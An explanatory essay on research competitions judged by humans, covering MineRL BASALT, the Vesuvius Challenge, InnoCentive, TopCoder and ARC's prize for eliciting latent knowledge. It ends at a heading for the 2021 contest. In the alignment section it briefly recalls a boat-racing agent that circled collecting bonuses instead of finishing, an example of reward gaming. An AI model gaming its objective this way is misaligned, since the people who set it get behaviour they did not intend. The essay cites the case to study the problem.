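# Can research competitions advance problems whose success must be judged by humans?

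## How a competition without an automatic score works

A research competition sets one problem for many people and rewards the best answers. A computer can score the answers to some problems, but for others a person has to look at each answer and judge how good it is. Two contests at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference differed in this way, although both took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. In MineRL Diamond, entrants wrote programs, called agents, that play the game and try to obtain a diamond. In MineRL BASALT, one task, described on the page *MakeWaterfall* on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, was to "build a beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture of it.

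The game software records every item an agent picks up, so finding a diamond can be scored without human judgment. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale that runs from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond, with each item counting once per attempt. An agent's score was its average over 100 attempts. The best entry on the track that allowed any method averaged 645.55 points and found 21 diamonds.

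The waterfall has no such scale. The agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water and a few tools, and it throws a snowball to mark when the photograph is taken. Software could check whether the agent had emptied a bucket, but not whether the result was beautiful. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) therefore planned to show people videos of two agents at a time and ask which had done the task better. The waterfall is a human-judged objective, meaning a goal for which people must assess each result because no program or measurement can determine whether it has been met.

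Many questions in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have objectives of this kind. Automatically scoring whether a system does what its designers meant would require a formal statement of what they meant, which researchers usually do not have. A system can satisfy whatever they write down instead without doing what they meant. Shah and colleagues recall an agent that was trained to score points in a boat-racing game and learned to circle forever collecting bonuses, without finishing the race.

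### Prizes and shared tasks

An inducement prize is money that an organiser promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or submits the best entry. Itad's *Ideas to Impact Literature review* (2019) contrasts it with recognition prizes such as the Nobel, which reward past achievement. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a workshop record, includes two early examples: the British Parliament's eighteenth-century prize for an instrument to find longitude at sea and Florence's competition for a design for its cathedral. A longitude instrument could be tested on a voyage to a port of known position, but someone had to choose among the cathedral designs.

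In a shared task, many research teams submit systems for the same problem, with the same data and evaluation, so that organisers can compare them. Shared tasks are widespread in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) reports a survey of organisers and participants. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), an overview from a German research consortium, includes "shared datasets and metrics" in its definition, but people can do the measuring. At WMT (2026), the yearly conference on machine translation, human assessments determine the ranking of competing systems. A contest can be both an inducement prize and a shared task, as BASALT was.

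Organisations differ on whether a prize should have a human-judged objective. Barbara Kowatsch, formerly of the European Commission, told the Washington workshop that when the Commission decides if a topic suits a prize, one factor is whether the organisers can verify results "against objective standards". A prize for a beautiful waterfall would not meet this test. Cecilia Conrad of the MacArthur Foundation described a competition for a $100 million investment that judged proposals on whether they were meaningful, evidence-based, feasible and durable. No instrument measures these qualities, and the foundation relied on many outside evaluators with published scoring rubrics.

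### From measured goals to judged ones

Software can fully measure goals like reaching a diamond, but the number still needs some interpretation. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on language models an hour of game time, and three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76 to 94% of runs. The agents' tools, like those in common use, could read the position of buried ore directly from the game's data. When the researchers limited the tools to what the agent had seen or touched, the same models succeeded in 32 to 40% of runs. The software counted diamonds correctly in both cases, but only the lower figures measure how well the agents search.

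Other goals are partly measured and partly judged. The Vesuvius Challenge offered $700,000 for reading scrolls carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius. The organisers asked for four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85% of the characters recoverable. Characters can be counted only after a papyrologist has judged whether the dark patches in an image are Greek letters. The organisers' papyrologists worked independently, and each recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other.

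Machine translation can be scored automatically, but the organisers of the WMT competition do not trust automatic measures to decide the final ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave a provisional automatic ranking, with a warning that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality measure to choose among them. Human evaluation was to replace this ranking. The 2026 rules dropped the provisional automatic ranking.

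In the most extreme case, a competition relies entirely on a panel's opinion. *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest for programs that build a village on an unfamiliar map. The organisers refused to set numerical criteria because they expected entrants to optimise for the numbers and neglect the design problem. They also doubted that anyone had defined sensible criteria. For example, a program could compute how orderly the arrangement of blocks is, but perfect regularity and pure randomness both make a bad village.

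### The stages of a judged contest

Organisers start by stating the problem, usually in ordinary language, as BASALT did with a paragraph of English for each task. Many contests add a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels for the judges to apply. Salge and colleagues named four criteria (adaptation to the terrain, functionality, evocative narrative and aesthetics) with sample questions under each, but they deliberately kept the instructions short and left judges to interpret them using their own expertise. The plan for BASALT relied more on examples, which showed judges how good particular performances were before the judging began.

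In these Minecraft contests, entrants then submit a program, which the organisers run on worlds the entrants have never seen. Salge and colleagues ran four village generators on three new maps. Eight judges, including architects, game designers and urbanists, walked through the twelve resulting villages as a player would.

Organisers screen entries before judging because judges have limited time. They remove entries that are incomplete or break the rules, and sometimes weak ones as well. Shah and colleagues had a fallback plan to pay for judging only the top entries on a public leaderboard. Under WMT's 2026 rules, by contrast, the organisers would not use automatic scores to drop weak systems, but could remove broken ones or, if the number of entries became extreme, the worst in one track. Harsh screening based on a crude measure may remove an entry that the judges would have liked.

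After judging, the organisers have to combine many separate opinions into one result. Salge and colleagues averaged them. BASALT's organisers wanted none of its four tasks to dominate, so for each task they subtracted the average score from each entry's score and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. When all entries perform about equally, dividing by the tiny spread turns trivial differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1, as they explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Such a rule can change who wins even when the judgments stay the same.

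The award may involve further checks or another decision. BASALT's organisers inspected the leading teams' code and retrained their agents to check that the new agents behaved like the submitted ones. At the MacArthur Foundation, the board, rather than the evaluators, made the final choice. Publication comes last. BASALT required entrants to release their code, WMT requires a paper on every system, and Salge and colleagues sent the judges' comments to the entrants.

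### Three ways to collect judgements

Judges can give each entry an absolute score. The organisers of the village contest used a scale from 0 to 10 and described its levels, so that 5 meant comparable to a naive human builder and 10 meant work that would be surprising even from a dedicated group of experts. The winner averaged 4.38, so the best program of the year still fell short of a naive human builder. Absolute scores can also be compared across years. *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) describes a later entry that scored 7.08 for aesthetics, compared with 4.21 for the first winner. The difference is evidence of progress only to the extent that different panels used the scale in the same way.

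The alternative that BASALT chose is pairwise comparison, in which a judge says which of two entries is better. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and assumes that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one. To turn comparisons into a ranking, organisers need a model of how judges choose. For testing with simulated judges, Shah and colleagues suggest a simple one. If entries A and B have qualities a and b, then

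P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b))),

where β stands for how consistently the judge picks the better entry. With equal qualities the chance is one half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. BASALT's organisers computed their scores with TrueSkill, a rating method that works on a similar principle. It keeps an estimated score and an uncertainty for every entry and updates them after each comparison, with a larger shift when the result is a surprise.

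The formula uses only the difference a − b, so adding ten to the quality of every entry changes no probability. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether the entries as a whole are excellent or hopeless. BASALT's organisers acknowledge in their retrospective that the scores mean nothing outside the group of agents compared, and that one year's scores are hard to compare with the next year's.

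It is also unclear whether comparison alone makes judges agree more. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators assess the same texts by several methods and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For English to German, agreement was 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.36 when they marked errors in two side by side, and 0.24 when they only picked the better of two. Most of the gain seems to require both comparison and detailed marking. Only picking the better translation cost an estimated third less.

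Organisers can also show entries side by side and still ask for an absolute score for each. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive ESA* that with three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered its neighbour's score by only about half a point. This seems the better choice for contests where entries are short enough to view together, since the scores keep their meaning from one year to the next.

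Judges can instead pass or fail each entry against a standard. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran such a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to answer honestly when it knows something its questioners may not. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. Under this method, counterexample judging, a proposal fails if anyone can describe a case in which it breaks down. A failure is informative because the entrant receives a specific reason and can dispute it. A pass is weaker evidence, since it means only that no known case breaks the proposal. Pass-or-fail judging also doesn't rank the successful entries, so ARC had to use its own discretion to decide which ideas were promising enough for larger prizes, up to $50,000.

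### What it means to advance a problem

Awarding a prize doesn't mean that a contest has advanced the problem, and a contest without a winner can still do some good. Nesta, a British foundation that runs prizes, looks at whether a contest produced a solution, whether the innovators became more capable, and whether anything changed in the wider field. A slightly different division is more useful for research problems.

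- **A solution** is an answer that meets the stated goal. The Vesuvius winners produced one, and the text they recovered is probably by the philosopher Philodemus, according to DW's *AI helps scientists read 'unreadable' Herculaneum scrolls*.
- **A new idea** is a method, or a better statement of the problem, that others can use. National Academies speakers mostly had technologies in mind, but Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, gives a conceptual example. In a shared task on fact-checking, annotators could not agree which claims were worth checking, and it emerged that some meant important claims, some verifiable ones, and some those an audience was likely to believe. Several teams then wrote papers on what the task should be.
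- **A useful failure or a dataset** is something later researchers can build on although nobody met the goal. No team obtained a diamond in the 2019 MineRL contest, and its organisers, in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), still called the outcome largely positive and planned to set the same task again. After two years of BASALT, its dataset *BEDD* (2023) gave researchers nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks.
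- **New people in the field** are researchers who start on the problem because of the contest and go on working on it. ARC named helping people to understand its problem well enough to contribute as a major purpose of its prizes.

Solutions, ideas and newcomers to the field each need their own evidence. Judges can recognise a solution at the competition, but an idea has succeeded only when other researchers take it up, and a newcomer counts only if they stay in the field. The number of entries is poor evidence for any of these. Zaghouani's own laboratory entered a large number of shared tasks between 2023 and 2025, partly to train students, and he concedes that this produced many papers of uneven scientific depth.

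## Three views of what prizes can do

People who agree on what counts as an advance still disagree about whether contests are a good way to get one. Some hold that open contests work, because the sponsor pays only for results and outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists could not. Others would spend the same money on salaries and grants, because a contest leaves most participants unpaid. A more cautious view is that contests suit only the parts of a problem where someone can check an answer or show that it is wrong. These views overlap, and some studies support more than one.

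### Open contests

A sponsor who hires a research team pays it whether or not it succeeds, while one who offers a prize pays little beyond the running costs if nobody succeeds. The prize sponsor also doesn't need to know beforehand who can solve the problem. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) illustrates this with the longitude prize. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged it, maintained that only astronomy could supply a method, but the method that worked in practice was a clock built by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker. A board that gave out grants on Newton's advice would presumably have given them to astronomers.

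The clockmaker is only one case. Jeppesen and Lakhani looked for a pattern across 166 problems from 26 firms, using the records of InnoCentive, a company that publishes problems from corporate laboratories and lets anyone try to solve them for a prize. They call this broadcast search. InnoCentive sent the problems to as many as 80,000 scientists. The firms' own researchers had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of trying. The average problem drew about 10 submissions and carried a prize of just under $30,000. The firms paid for solutions to 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

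Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted entries and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked and for who chose to enter, each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Of the winners, 72.5% had drawn on an earlier solution, either their own or someone else's. Outsiders may therefore have an advantage because they know methods that are routine in another field.

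The estimate is fragile. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). They also found that women were more likely to win, which they attribute to the different perspective that comes from being kept at the margins of science, but only seven of the winners who replied were women. The firms were also posting problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, so the specialists' usual methods had already been tried. Outsiders can clearly win on such problems, and that is enough to support open entry. But it doesn't show that they would beat specialists on a problem nobody has tried yet.

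The other half of the case for open contests is statistical. Suppose that the quality of each entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one entry falls below a point x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x), so the chance that all n entries fall below it is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best entry, n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the bell curve itself. Averaging x over that density gives

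expected quality of the best entry = μ + σ·m(n), where m(n) = ∫ x·n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

The integral gives m(n) = 1.54 for 10 entries, 2.16 for 40 and 2.75 for 200. The typical entry is no better in a large contest than in a small one, but a sponsor who needs only one good answer still benefits. The gains shrink quickly, though. The first 10 entries put the best one 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the next 190 add only 1.21.

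These gains depend on the draws being independent. If entrants have read the same papers and try the same approach, they will tend to succeed or fail together. When half of the variance in quality comes from a factor all entries share, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √0.5. The best of 40 entries is then expected to be 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 10 independent ones. This is a good reason to value outsiders, who may try different approaches, even if they are no better than specialists on average.

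Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested whether more entrants raise the best result, using records from TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder split the entrants into "rooms" of at most 20, who competed mainly against each other. The number in a room varied by chance, partly because some people signed up but didn't appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms that faced the same problem with different numbers of rivals. Their data included 9,661 such contests on 645 problems. Software scored every solution, and the researchers adjusted for the entrants' skill ratings.

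Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a typical level of about 283. The best score fell by only 0.9, which is indistinguishable from no change. About half of the problems each belonged to a single area, such as geometry, and had a standard method of solution. On these, each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, where it was less clear how to begin, each extra rival raised the best score by about 2.2 points.

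That last figure is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1, so the true gain could easily be zero. The contrast between the two types of problem is better established, and it favours open entry where nobody knows which approach will work. But nearly all of these rooms had 15 to 20 people, who worked for just over an hour on problems that software could score. The result may not hold when hundreds of people work for months and a panel judges their submissions.

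### The Vesuvius Challenge

The Vesuvius Challenge, which set out to read closed papyrus scrolls, is probably the most successful open contest that depended on expert judges. Brent Seales, a computer scientist who had worked on the scrolls for two decades, launched it in March 2023 with the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to EduceLab, Seales's laboratory at the University of Kentucky, the prize money grew from $200,000 to $1 million as more than 30 donors joined. Reading a closed scroll means scanning it with X-rays, tracing the crumpled layers of papyrus through the scan and flattening them (segmentation), and then detecting ink that barely shows up in X-rays. At the launch, nobody had found a single letter inside these scrolls, and most of the organisers put the chance of success within the year below 30%.

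Under the rules in Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)*, a character counted towards the four required passages only if a reader could identify it on its own, without the guesses from context that papyrologists normally make. A technical panel of six tried to reproduce each result from the entrant's code, and a panel of six papyrologists then judged whether the images showed genuine, plausible Greek.

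The technical panel mattered because machine-learning models can produce false patterns that resemble their training data. The leading models processed only a tiny patch of papyrus at a time and marked spots of ink, so they could not draw a whole letter. Different teams had also produced nearly the same images of the same area using different models. The papyrologists then received the entries with the names removed and could concentrate on reading.

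The judges unanimously chose the entry by Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin; Luke Farritor, a 21-year-old undergraduate; and Julian Schilliger, a robotics student in Zurich. The entry met the target and showed another 11 columns of text, more than 2,000 characters in all. Three other teams tied for second place and received $50,000 each.

Judges can all agree and still be wrong. The best evidence for this verdict came more than two years later, from a kind of check that few judged contests get. The organisers describe a sharper scan that made the ink in the same scroll directly visible (Vesuvius Challenge, *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time*, 2026). The ink matched the winning text one-to-one.

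The contest's design deserves much of the credit. A single large prize would have given contestants a reason to hide their progress. The organisers therefore added smaller prizes about every two months, mostly between $1,000 and $10,000, and required the winners to publish their code. Casey Handmer won one for noticing a faint "crackle" in the scans that seemed to form letters. Farritor trained a model on that pattern and became the first person to read a word inside a scroll. Nader found his first letters by adapting models from a separate contest on loose fragments. Schilliger had won three prizes for segmentation tools before the three formed a team.

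The later rounds have a more mixed record. Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* offered $100,000 to the first team to read 90% of each of four scrolls, up from the 5% of one scroll read in 2023. Its list of awards, which runs to November 2026 and totals $2,199,250, lists no winner for that prize. Vesuvius Challenge did award narrower prizes, including $60,000 in December 2024 for faster segmentation and $60,000 in May 2025 for the first title found in a sealed scroll. The pair who found the title had entered the 2023 contest less than two months before it closed and missed the main prizes. They told Vesuvius Challenge that "unresolved ambition" had brought them back.

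In June 2026 the organisers' own team announced that it had read all that survives of one scroll, about 22 columns of what seems to be a Stoic work on ethics. The list of awards has no prize for this either. The organisers then put all their data, code and models online and offered a new $1 million prize, as Balmer reported in *Complete text of carbonised Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time* (2026). According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, entrants have until June 2027 to unroll one of 13 scrolls completely, with no more than eight hours of human input. Papyrologists will score each column independently, and at least 70% of its surviving characters must be legible.

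Since 2024 the organisers have also offered prizes for the first letters found in a given scroll, and the current version pays $50,000 for ten legible letters within four square centimetres. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a scroll that drew 25 submissions. Several of them had shown the same eight letters for almost a month, but the papyrologists could not agree whether the next mark was a mu or a nu. A slightly clearer image then revealed a stroke that nobody had seen, and the panel agreed that the mark was in fact two letters, alpha and iota. The judges were right to wait for a better image, but a panel that disagrees about the merits of an essay usually has no comparable evidence to wait for.

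### Funding people instead

The same scroll shows what critics dislike about prizes. Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill received the $50,000, while Henderson and Nicolardi thanked eight other entrants who had worked on the same patch and come close. The monthly software prizes are similar. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *$33.5K awarded in July*, the organisers reviewed 58 submissions in July 2026 and paid 13 teams and individuals, with $20,000 of the $33,500 going to the best one. This arrangement moves the sponsor's risk to the entrants, who are usually less able to bear it.

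The 117 unsolved problems on InnoCentive drew an average of 7 submissions each, about 820 altogether, and the losing entrants in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey reported an average of 33 hours of work. If those hours are typical, scientists spent about 27,000 hours on problems for which nobody received anything. The firms had good reason to like this system, but people who need a salary have less, so a field that relies on prizes may get entries mainly from people with other means of support.

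Rivals may also discourage each other. The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Let the prize be worth V, and measure effort in money. An entrant who spends x while the rivals together spend R can expect to gain

V·x/(x + R) − x.

More effort is worthwhile until one more dollar raises the expected winnings by exactly a dollar, that is, until V·R/(x + R)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike they all spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x + R = nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

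x = (n − 1)V/n².

For a $100,000 prize, each of two entrants would do $25,000 worth of work. With ten entrants, each would do $9,000 worth, and with forty, about $2,400 worth. The combined work of ten or forty entrants would be worth nearly as much as the prize, but the sponsor usually needs only one entry.

| Entrants | Best of n draws, in standard deviations above the mean | Effort by each entrant | Effort by all entrants |
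|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.09V | 0.90V |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.024V | 0.975V |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.005V | 0.995V |

The second column of this table supports having many entrants and the third supports having two, so it helps to put luck and effort into one model. Suppose that an entry's quality is the natural logarithm of the effort behind it plus a random amount of luck, and that the best entry wins. If luck follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail, each entrant's chance of winning is exactly the Tullock share. Going from 10 to 40 entrants raises the best entry's quality by ln 4, or 1.39, through the extra draws of luck, but the drop in each entrant's effort lowers it by ln(0.09/0.0244), or 1.31. The net gain from thirty more entrants is only 0.08, about 6% of the standard deviation of luck.

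If luck counts for twice as much, the same step gains 1.47, which is more than half of the now larger standard deviation. A large field is therefore hardly worth having unless the outcome depends mostly on who happens to find the right approach. Boudreau and colleagues found much the same at TopCoder. The calculation also assumes that judges always pick the best entry. If they make mistakes, some of the benefit of the extra entries would be lost.

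The model probably exaggerates how much rivals discourage effort. When a field grows from 15 to 20 entrants, the formula implies that each entrant's effort falls by 24%, but Boudreau and colleagues' estimate implies that the average score falls by only about 8%. Scores don't measure effort directly, so the comparison is rough. Still, only about a third of TopCoder's contests offered cash, and its managers saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. Entrants also wanted a good public rating, which employers looked at, and many liked to compete. Adding rivals doesn't reduce these rewards in the way it reduces each entrant's chance of winning a single cash prize.

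Economists who considered only incentives mostly concluded that a sponsor should restrict entry. Boudreau and colleagues cite two models, by Che and Gale (2003) and by Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in which the ideal number of competitors is two. These models support small contests, but the case for grants needs a further argument. One such argument concerns trust, and it is particularly important when people have to judge the results.

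A court can establish whether someone has reached a measured goal, but if the sponsor alone judges the entries, it can declare that none was good enough and keep both the prize money and whatever it learned from reading them. Researchers who foresee this will put in less work or stay away. The economist Curtis Taylor addressed this problem in a 1995 model of research whose quality no court can verify. His solution is for the sponsor to promise a fixed sum to the best entry, however good or bad it is. Anyone can see whether the sponsor has paid, and because it has to pay the same sum regardless, it gains nothing by understating the quality of the entries. The drawback is that the sponsor must pay even when all the entries are poor.

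Actual contests deal with the problem only in part. At InnoCentive, the firm's own scientists judge the submissions without knowing who wrote them, and the firm may reject them all. To stop firms from using what they have rejected, their contracts allow InnoCentive to audit the output of their laboratories. An audit might reveal that a firm is using a rejected chemical process, but it would be much harder to show that a research group had changed its thinking after reading a rejected argument. The Vesuvius organisers also kept some discretion. Under their 2023 rules, they could pay the teams that came closest if nobody met the threshold, but they did not have to. They guarded against suspicion by publishing the threshold and using a panel of outside scholars with reputations of their own.

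Advocates of funding people can also point out that the Vesuvius Challenge, the showpiece for prizes, relied on employees. In the summer of 2023 the organisers hired three people full time to do the segmentation by hand, a decision that was controversial at the time. Vesuvius Challenge explains that before anyone could detect ink, it was hard to tell a good segment from a bad one, and a prize for quantity would have encouraged bad ones. It adds that the work was tedious and slow to learn, and that the organisers wanted to guarantee some pay for it, which a prize can't do. Handmer found his crackle in segments these employees had made.

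Two of those reasons apply to many other human-judged problems: nobody can yet recognise good work, and learning how to do it takes a long time. But grants also require judgement. A funder has to choose among applicants before seeing any results, and then can't easily tell how hard the recipients are working. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention the difficulty of monitoring effort as a reason sponsors turn from research contracts to contests. The case for grants is strongest when the sponsor knows who the capable people are, which the longitude board did not.

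### Contests for the parts that can be checked

A narrower case for contests is that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Jeppesen and Lakhani use a distinction drawn in 1973 by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. A well-structured problem has a known starting point and a known test for a solution, while an ill-structured one lacks them. Most real problems begin as ill-structured, and people make them manageable by dividing them into parts with their own tests. Jeppesen and Lakhani hold that outsiders can compete usefully only after a problem has been divided this way. The sponsor need not know how to solve a part but must be able to state what would count as solving it. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write such a statement before publishing its problem, so the 29.5% success rate applies to problems that had already been prepared in this way.

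People may be able to show that an answer is wrong even when no test can establish that it is right. After the programming stage, TopCoder gave entrants 15 minutes to read their rivals' code and propose an input that would make it fail. A successful challenger gained 50 points, and the rival lost every point for that problem. An unsuccessful challenger lost 25 points, which discouraged wild guesses. TopCoder then added each successful challenge to the tests it ran on everyone's code. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge applied a similar idea to written proposals, with ARC's researchers supplying the counterexamples.

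This approach has two advantages for a sponsor who doubts the judges. People with different tastes can all verify a specific failure, so it matters less who sits on the panel. The approach also eases the problem of trust, because the sponsor must produce a counterexample to reject an entry. However, the sponsor needs to find people who will look for failures.

The Vesuvius Challenge organisers have moved some way in this direction. They came to care most about segmentation, whose quality is hard to judge directly, but they realised that readable text appears when the layers are traced correctly. For a later $200,000 prize for reading an entire scroll, they relaxed the requirements on ink, and they explain in *New Prizes and an Update on Progress* that ink stayed in the criteria mainly as an instant check on the segmentation. For the current prizes, entrants must also run their methods on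 material whose text is already known. Papyrologists are still needed, but with both checks they have to take less on trust.

The part of a problem that has a good test may not be the part that matters. In 2023 the organisers ran a $100,000 contest, separate from the main prize, to detect ink on fragments that had broken off the scrolls. Photographs of the fragments showed where the ink was, so software could score the entries. Hundreds of teams built excellent models, but these seemed not to work on the closed scrolls and became useful only after Nader adapted them. Handmer made his discovery separately, by staring at the scans. The contest contributed a good deal in the end, but its scores were a poor measure of how close anyone was to reading a scroll.

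Somebody also has to divide up the problem first. Seales and his colleagues could do so because twenty years of research had shown them that scanning, segmentation and ink detection were separate tasks. Under this view, a problem that nobody yet knows how to divide should not be put to a contest. People on salaries or grants have to do the early work, and in practice the question is often when to hold a contest.

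### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether it is fair to let people volunteer to work without pay. Most of it is about factual questions that evidence from past contests could settle.

- **Can judges recognise the best entry?** The gain from many attempts exists only if they can. The papyrologists could, and a better scan proved them right, but they were reading letters. If judges of less definite work often disagree, much of the advantage of a large field disappears.
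- **What does it cost to judge one more entry?** Going from 40 to 200 entries adds 0.59 standard deviations to the best one, even if nobody reduces their effort. The sponsor has to pay for 160 more assessments to get it. Where experts need days for each entry, that money might support a researcher instead.
- **Do entrants improve the work or only its appearance?** The Vesuvius organisers could rerun the code to see whether a letter was really there. If a problem has no such check and entrants learn what pleases the panel, a contest may reward the wrong thing, and the case for keeping to refutable parts becomes much stronger.
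- **Would the winners have done the work anyway?** A prize that goes to people who were already working on the problem adds little, whatever the quality of the winning entry. Open contests look best if they bring in people like the students who read the first scroll, whom a grant committee might never have heard of.
- **Do the checkable parts contain the real difficulty?** If they do, a sponsor can avoid most of the trouble with judges by running contests on those parts alone. If the difficulty lies in deciding what the problem is, the sponsor has to choose between trusting a panel to judge entries and trusting a funder to choose people.

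## The MineRL BASALT competitions

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 come closest to a direct test of whether competitions judged by people can advance research. People had to judge the results, the subject was a problem in AI alignment, and the organisers of the 2022 contest published thousands of individual judgements along with the ranking. In 2021, BASALT also shared a website and an online community with MineRL Diamond, a contest scored by software, so the two can be roughly compared.

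### Four tasks without a reward function

Researchers usually train a game-playing agent with a reward function, a program that awards points for the behaviour they want. BASALT had none. Entrants received a short description of each task in English and recordings of people doing it. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the descriptions from 2022:

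- In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave and end the game inside it. Digging down to one is against the rules.
- In the waterfall task, it has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and move to a good viewpoint. Whatever is on the screen when the agent ends the game counts as its photograph.
- In the animal pen task, it has five minutes to fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house. The pen needs a gate, and the agent must not harm the village.
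- In the house task, it has twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, and then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof.

A program could count the animals in a pen, but one that recognises an appropriate place or a village's style would be much harder to write.

The organisers wanted to encourage research on learning from human feedback. Shah and colleagues use this term for any technique in which an agent learns what people want from information they provide, such as demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. They give the example of a virtual assistant whose user asks it to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A sensible assistant would point this out, but nobody can list in advance every order it should question.

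Existing tests were poorly suited to this research because an agent could learn the intended behavior from the game itself. In many Atari games, an agent that does anything other than what the designers intended soon dies, so agents that never see the score and only seek out new experiences still score well. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can wander around indefinitely without building anything.

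Entrants could use any method, as long as they didn't extract hidden data from the game. The organisers reasoned that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems. They hoped that four different tasks would encourage general methods over instructions written by hand for each task, but no rule required entrants to use general methods.

### From pairs of videos to a score

For each comparison, a judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world. In 2022, judges answered several questions about each pair, but the ranking depended on which agent they thought had done the task better overall. They could also call a draw.

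TrueSkill, the method that turned these answers into scores, describes each agent's skill by a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation s, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. An agent's performance in a single video is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. The judge prefers A if its performance exceeds B's by more than some margin ε, and calls a draw if the gap is smaller. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, as before,

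P(judge prefers A) = Φ(z), where z = (m_A − m_B − ε)/c and c² = 2β² + s_A² + s_B².

When A wins, its mean rises by (s_A²/c)·v and B's falls by (s_B²/c)·v, where v = φ(z)/Φ(z) is large when the result was unlikely. A draw moves the two means closer. Every comparison reduces the uncertainty about both agents.

TrueSkill's usual starting values are m = 25, s = 8.33 and β = 4.17. If two new agents are compared and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2 and the loser's falls to 20.8. If they are compared again, each mean shifts by 1.8 points if the same agent wins and by 5.7 if the other does. Later comparisons have much less effect. A typical uncertainty at the end of the 2021 contest was 0.7, and a win between two equally rated agents with that uncertainty shifts each mean by less than 0.1.

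The organisers calculated separate scores for the four tasks, since an agent that finds caves may be unable to build a house. To combine them, they converted each score x into

(x − μ)/max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task, and then averaged the results. The lower limit of 1 mattered most on the house task in 2021, where every agent performed about equally badly and σ was only about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 would have made the tiny differences between them eleven times larger.

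The organisers' limit was sensible, but it determined who won. Shah and colleagues' proposal originally planned to scale every task to a standard deviation of 1. Under that plan, without the limit, the scores published in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* would have put a team called obsidian first and KAIROS, the actual winner, fourth. A team called mina would have risen to third, mostly because its houses scored 0.18 above average, a difference well within the uncertainty of about 0.7.

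### The 2021 contest

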